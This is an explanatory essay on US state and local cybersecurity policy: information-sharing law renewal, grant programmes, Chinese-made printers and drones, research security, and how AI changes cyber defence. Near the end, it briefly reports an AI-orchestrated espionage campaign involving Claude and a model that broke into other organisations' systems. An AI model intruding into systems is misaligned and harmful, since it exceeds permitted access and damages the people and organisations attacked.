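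Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal of the information-sharing law. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the law with the agency that has the same initials. Trump's cyber officials want Congress to renew the law without conditions.

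Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked negotiators to accept the House language. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have much less time to warn one another.

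The uncertainty seems to have done limited harm so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This fits Lips's view that the 2015 law had not solved the problem, but the evidence is weak because the protections were in force for part of the time and companies could expect Congress to restore them.

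### What Lips told the Senate in 2021

Lips testified at the June 2021 Senate hearing on threats to states and localities. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Paul was its senior Republican. Lips cited an estimate that American organisations had suffered 65,000 ransomware attacks in 2020, more than seven an hour. He made four recommendations, most of which would have cost the federal government little.

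Lips first asked Congress to make federal security rules consistent. A state that handles tax records, Social Security data and health data must follow rules from several federal agencies. GAO had found that between 49 and 79 percent of the agencies' requirements had conflicting parameters. For example, one agency might require a state to lock an account after three wrong passwords, while another allows five.

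When two rules conflict, a state can often satisfy both by following the stricter one, but it still has to keep track of the differences and answer to several sets of auditors. Oklahoma's chief information officer said his office had spent 10,712 hours on compliance in one year. That is about five full-time jobs at 2,080 hours each, and Lips said the work took up nearly half the team's time.

Some of that work would remain under any rules. If consistent rules had saved half of it, Oklahoma would have gained the equivalent of about two and a half security staff without any new money. OMB had told federal agencies to coordinate their requirements but had not made them do so, and Lips wanted Congress to require it. In January 2026 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) was still asking Congress for simpler federal rules, according to *Restoring State and Local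 Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026).

Lips also wanted NIST to say which recommendations in its cybersecurity framework mattered most, since there were more than 100, too many for a small town to work through easily. He preferred the approach of a Biden administration memo that listed five specific steps for companies to take against ransomware. He also asked agencies to warn states about vulnerable products before they bought them. A short list would help the part-time security manager at a water utility, but someone would still have to do the work. CISA's regional advisers could help with that, but the 2027 budget would reduce their number.

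For the longer term, Lips proposed reviewing whether the government was spending enough on cyber threats compared with other dangers. Biden had requested $9.4 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity and $753 billion for national defence. Lips suggested that Congress look for savings to pay for any new programme. GAO had estimated that the government made $175 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2019, meaning payments it should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Agencies reported about $75 billion of that as a monetary loss.

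### Old grants or new ones?

Several senators wanted a new grant programme for state and local cybersecurity. Lips's remaining recommendation, and his most contentious, was to use existing money first. DHS already gave states and localities more than $1 billion a year in homeland security grants. It had required them to spend 5 percent of that money on cybersecurity and was raising the share to 7.5 percent.

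Those percentages would not buy very much:

| Share of $1 billion | Total a year | Average for each of 56 states and territories | Security specialists nationwide, at an assumed $150,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 percent | $50 million | about $893,000 | about 333 |
| 7.5 percent | $75 million | about $1.34 million | 500 |

The increase would pay for about three more specialists in each state or territory, shared among its towns, schools and hospitals. Lips said Congress could demand a larger share. Raising $250 million a year would have required a 25 percent share.

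His stronger evidence was an OMB report from 2020, which found that states had not spent $2.7 billion of the $5.3 billion they had received since 2015 through two homeland security grant programmes. Lips estimated that at least $2 billion was still available. But states may already have committed some of that money, for example to a contractor for emergency radios, and Lips did not say in his testimony how much. The unspent money was also a one-off sum, whereas security staff need salaries every year.

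Moving grant money to cybersecurity also means taking it from other uses. Lips replied that GAO and Senator Coburn had questioned whether the grants were reducing risk or merely paying for routine public safety. If they were only paying for routine public safety, states would lose less by moving the money.

Later audits support both sides. GAO's *Federal Grants* identified 27 existing programmes that could pay for cybersecurity, and agencies tracked about $827 million going to it through ten of them in fiscal 2019 to 2022, so Lips was right that other money was available. But none of the programmes was specifically for cybersecurity. Murakami (2023), in *These federal grants could help shore up your cyberdefences*, reported GAO's warning that smaller governments often lack people who can write grant applications. A dedicated programme can at least keep cybersecurity from competing with purchases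 such as fire engines, and can direct money to places that would otherwise miss out.

Later in 2021, Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, with $1 billion in dedicated funding over four years, and required states to direct 80 percent of the money to local services.

GAO found that the programme had funded 839 projects in 33 states and territories by August 2024. StateScoop reported that about $42 million went to identifying risks, such as taking stock of a government's equipment and its vulnerabilities, and $22 million to detecting attacks. Recipients generally liked the programme, but some struggled with inexperienced grant staff and turnover. Recipients also had to pay a larger share of the cost each year.

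These figures show what states bought, but not whether they suffered fewer or less damaging attacks. They also support Lips's concern about how well the government runs grants. Nearly three years after Congress created the programme, DHS had provided only $172 million, or 17 percent of the total, which suggests that a dedicated programme could be slow too.

The programme expired in September 2025. Its final round offered $91.75 million, according to HigherGov's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2025), not much more than the $75 million that a 7.5 percent share of the older grants would have provided. A House bill to renew it through 2033 has stalled in the Senate. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million to cover one year, and NASCIO made renewal a priority again in August.

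The federal government has also withdrawn part of its funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gave free monitoring and other services to 18,000 organisations, including schools, public hospitals and utilities. Projects from the last round of grants can continue until August 2029, but states will then have to find other money to keep them going.

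## Chinese technology and AI as security risks

In *Improving State and Local Governments' Acquisition Security Management*, a report Lincoln Network released on 16 December 2020, Lips argued that states and localities were creating some of their own security problems by continuing to buy products that federal agencies had banned because of links to foreign governments. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Why Congress and Federal Agencies Must Improve State and Local Governments’ Cybersecurity* (2020), which summarises the report, the products came from the computer company Lenovo, the drone maker DJI and Lexmark, a printer maker that then had Chinese owners.

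A shortage of expertise was part of the explanation. A town that needs 30 printers will probably compare prices and may never hear that a federal department considers one model unsafe. Yet local governments hold health and financial records, and their schools manage information on more than 50 million children.

### How a printer could become a leak

China Tech Threat, an advocacy group, had given a similar warning in February 2020. It found that at least 43 states held important IT contracts with Chinese-owned companies, according to Nextgov's *Report Warns of Tech Threats From ‘Other’ Chinese Companies* (2020). The Washington Examiner's *Beware the office printer* reported that the group's founder, Roslyn Layton, pointed out that printers keep sensitive data from print jobs on internal drives.

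The group worried mainly that suppliers might hand over government data. As The Washington Times (2020) summarised the argument, a state contract could let Lexmark or Lenovo receive such data, and Beijing could demand it under a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. For example, if a county court returned a leased printer with copies of custody records still on its drive, Chinese officials might be able to get the records from a supplier that has to obey Beijing. The risk is much smaller if the court wipes the drive first.

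Intruders can also exploit security flaws in equipment to get into a network. Layton, in *New York Spent $28 Million on Restricted Chinese Tech*, cites a 2019 audit in which the Pentagon's inspector general warned that Lexmark printers had stored and transmitted network credentials in plain text. An intruder who read those credentials could use them to log in elsewhere on the network. An intruder from any country could do this, and the same flaw would be just as dangerous in an American printer.

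Ownership matters most if a government can order a supplier to sabotage its own product. The SolarWinds attackers had to break into an American company before they could tamper with its updates, but Beijing might be able to simply order a Chinese supplier to do it. This is a reasonable concern about any equipment that takes regular updates, but it does not show that Chinese intelligence has obtained state records through these printers and laptops.

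The word "banned" also overstates how consistent federal policy was. Layton mentions a 2006 State Department ban on Lenovo computers, but it applied to classified networks. Federal buyers, like the states, also overlooked the warnings. The Pentagon audit found that Defense Department employees had bought $32.8 million of products with known security vulnerabilities in 2018.

### Warnings, grant conditions and Georgetown's count

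Lips wanted federal agencies to tell states and localities about flaws in off-the-shelf products. He also wanted Congress to stop states and localities from spending federal grants on equipment that would put sensitive data at risk. Warnings cost little to issue, but buyers can ignore them. Grant conditions are harder to ignore, but they apply only to federal money. A police department could still use local taxes to buy a drone that the grant conditions prohibit, and spend its grant on radios.

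Congress had already used this method for some Chinese equipment. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation law restricted federal purchases of certain telecommunications and video surveillance gear and barred agencies from paying for it through grants. Lips's proposal would have extended the method to other products.

Two years later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used procurement records to show, in *Public entities in nearly every state use federally banned foreign tech*, that between 2015 and 2021 at least 1,681 state and local public bodies in 49 states bought from companies the federal government had banned. The count covered five makers of telecoms and surveillance equipment, including Huawei and Hikvision, but not Lexmark, Lenovo or DJI. It still supports Lips's broader point that federal restrictions often failed to change what states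 bought.

The risk may be smaller than the number suggests. The public bodies made nearly 5,700 transactions, an average of three to four each over seven years. Some of those purchases came before Congress passed Section 889 in 2018, and a purchase record does not show whether a camera is still in use or what it can see. Still, only Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont had tried to deal with the problem, according to CSET's *Banned in D.C*. Axios' *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings* (2022) reported that Georgetown's researchers recommended that states bring their rules closer to federal policy.

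### Drones and the price of replacing them

In their August 2023 article on drones, Schönander and Lips argued that the government was using a company with close links to Beijing to collect highly sensitive information. The Army had stopped using DJI drones in 2017, and the Interior Department had grounded its Chinese drones in 2020. But the Federal Aviation Administration still owned more than a dozen Chinese drones, and Congress was considering whether to ban them from the agency's inspections. Schönander and Lips supported that ban and wanted Congress to find out which federal, state and local agencies used Chinese drones. They presumed that police departments had bought some of them with DHS grants.

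States buy Chinese drones mainly because of price, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How to End State and Local Agencies’ Dependence on Chinese Drones* (2023). Responses to more than 100 public records requests showed that, on average, 85 percent of the drones bought by state transportation, forestry and wildlife agencies were Chinese. The Chinese drones cost $5.3 million, about two-thirds of the agencies' drone spending.

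If 85 percent of the drones were Chinese and accounted for two-thirds of the spending, the others cost about 2.8 times as much each. Replacing the Chinese drones at the others' average price would cost roughly $15 million. The true figure could be quite different, since the more expensive drones may have been larger or better equipped.

The commentary suggested that homeland security grants could help pay for replacements. Lips had already proposed using more of that money for cybersecurity, and whatever states spend on replacements would not be available for that purpose.

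DJI and its affiliates responded to the restrictions by forming the Drone Advocacy Alliance, which opposes limits on market access based on a product's country of origin. Schönander and Lips urged lawmakers not to be swayed by the company's lobbying. A fire department that can afford only three drones where it used to buy eight has a real problem, even though DJI has an obvious interest in the outcome.

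Congress has since banned federal agencies from buying or using drones from DJI and Autel, another Chinese manufacturer, according to National Security Journal. As introduced, the American Security Drone Act, which Schönander and Lips had discussed, would also have barred recipients of federal grants from buying the drones with that money, as the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan American Security Drone Act* explains. Lips had proposed essentially the same condition in 2020.

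### American research and Chinese AI

Lips's writing on AI and national security is about research that might help China. In a January 2024 Fox News article, *Why is US funding research to help China win the AI arms race?*, he discussed a House Republican investigation into $30 million in federal research funding for an AI scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The scientist had moved to China in 2020 and, Lips wrote, was contributing to Beijing's AI efforts. The National Science Foundation learned that the scientist was collaborating with the Chinese government only after awarding the funds.

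Lips blamed weak vetting. GAO had found that the databases agencies used to screen applicants lacked necessary information, and the Treasury Department said that missing addresses and birth dates let applicants conceal their identities. Without a birth date, an agency checking a common name may not know which person it has found. Lips wanted Congress to make agencies, including the intelligence services, share more information about foreign threats to research, as Congress had done for terrorism after 2001. Sharing information could expose an applicant's hidden ties, but it could not show who would move abroad after receiving a grant.

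He also wanted colleges to disclose more of the money they receive from abroad. They must already report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more, and a House bill, the DETERRENT Act, would lower the threshold to $50,000. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The U.S. Should Secure Federally Funded Research* (2024) noted that stricter enforcement under the first Trump administration had uncovered more than $6 billion in unreported contributions.

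By then Lips could cite many more cases. A 2024 House investigation had found that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies funded more than 8,000 papers whose authors included people with links to China. The foundation's commentary described this as theft. When Temin suggested that the Chinese researchers had gained access by contributing to the work, Lips agreed and called it "a partnership essentially". That description is more accurate, and it changes the remedy. Agencies have to decide which partnerships to fund, because better network defences will not stop a scientist from learning while legitimately working on a project.

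The number of papers is also a poor measure of the damage. One paper on heat-resistant materials for missiles might help the Chinese military more than a hundred on routine problems. American researchers presumably also learned something from their Chinese co-authors. Lips acknowledged that much of the work was open research, and he told Temin that foreign students were valuable to the United States and that some foreign funding was benign.

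Prosecutors have struggled to prove that researchers who hid foreign ties were also spies. The Federation of American Scientists argues that failed prosecutions have made researchers more resistant to security measures and helped Beijing turn academics and Asian Americans against the government. This is a better argument for careful vetting than for abandoning it, since an agency doesn't need to prove espionage to refuse to fund someone who conceals a conflict of interest.

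The second Trump administration has taken up part of Lips's agenda. In April 2025 the president ordered stronger enforcement of the disclosure rules for colleges, according to The Regulatory Review's *Protecting U.S. Research From Foreign Influence* (2026). That July, Lips, Schönander and Elsa Johnson published *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security*, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025). A year later, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, still called for greater safeguards at a hearing, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*.

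However, grants are only one way for American AI research to reach China. Starks (2026) reported in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* that US security agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of illegally distilling American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It does not require a federal grant, so the vetting Lips proposed would not prevent it.

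### What AI does to the older arguments

Lips does not appear to have published anything on AI in cyberattack or defence. His other recent writing on AI concerns the workforce and the use of AI to review regulations. Any account of how AI affects his criticism of EINSTEIN is therefore an inference from his older work.

AI worsens the weakness Lips identified in signature-based detection. If a gang uses AI to attack 100 towns with a different version of its malware for each, a signature written after the first attack may protect none of the other 99. Nick Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, warned that AI was reducing the cost of attacks and the skill they require, according to Kauffman's *CISA executive warns OT sector*.

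His warning followed reports of an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that involved Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Starks reported that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, the company's fourth such incident. If software can devise new attacks quickly, defences that depend on someone first describing each attack will fall further behind.

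AI may also weaken DHS's argument in defence of EINSTEIN that other layers of security would catch what it missed. CSET researcher Andrew Lohn argued that adaptive attackers working on a large scale could break down layered defences, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Extra layers help partly because each one takes an attacker time to get through, so they deter less if software can keep trying different approaches with little effort from the attacker.

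Defenders can use the same abilities to fix software before anyone attacks it. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that has since found thousands of vulnerabilities but can also work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Repairing software flaws early could prevent attacks that EINSTEIN would not have recognised. It would probably have helped federal agencies less against the SolarWinds attack, because fixing flaws in the original program does not protect a customer who installs a version that intruders have altered.

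The federal government is trying to get these tools to defenders quickly. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order also calls for state and local authorities to get more access to AI defence tools, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The order asked agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models.

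Some of Lips's older complaints could apply to the clearinghouse. Companies join it voluntarily, and he had criticised CISA's voluntary data-sharing programme for attracting few participants. The Treasury leads it, adding another department to a system where he already thought nobody was in charge. CISA did not receive initial access to Mythos when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

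Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that AI had "dragged to the surface" problems that had existed for decades, Starks reported. Cairncross blamed a lack of resources and neglect of basic security, much as Lips had. Later that month he said the government was working with infrastructure operators to deploy AI models and wanted incentives to replace ageing systems that manufacturers no longer support (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). An AI model might find a flaw in a water utility's old control software in minutes, but if the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the utility may still have to buy a new system.
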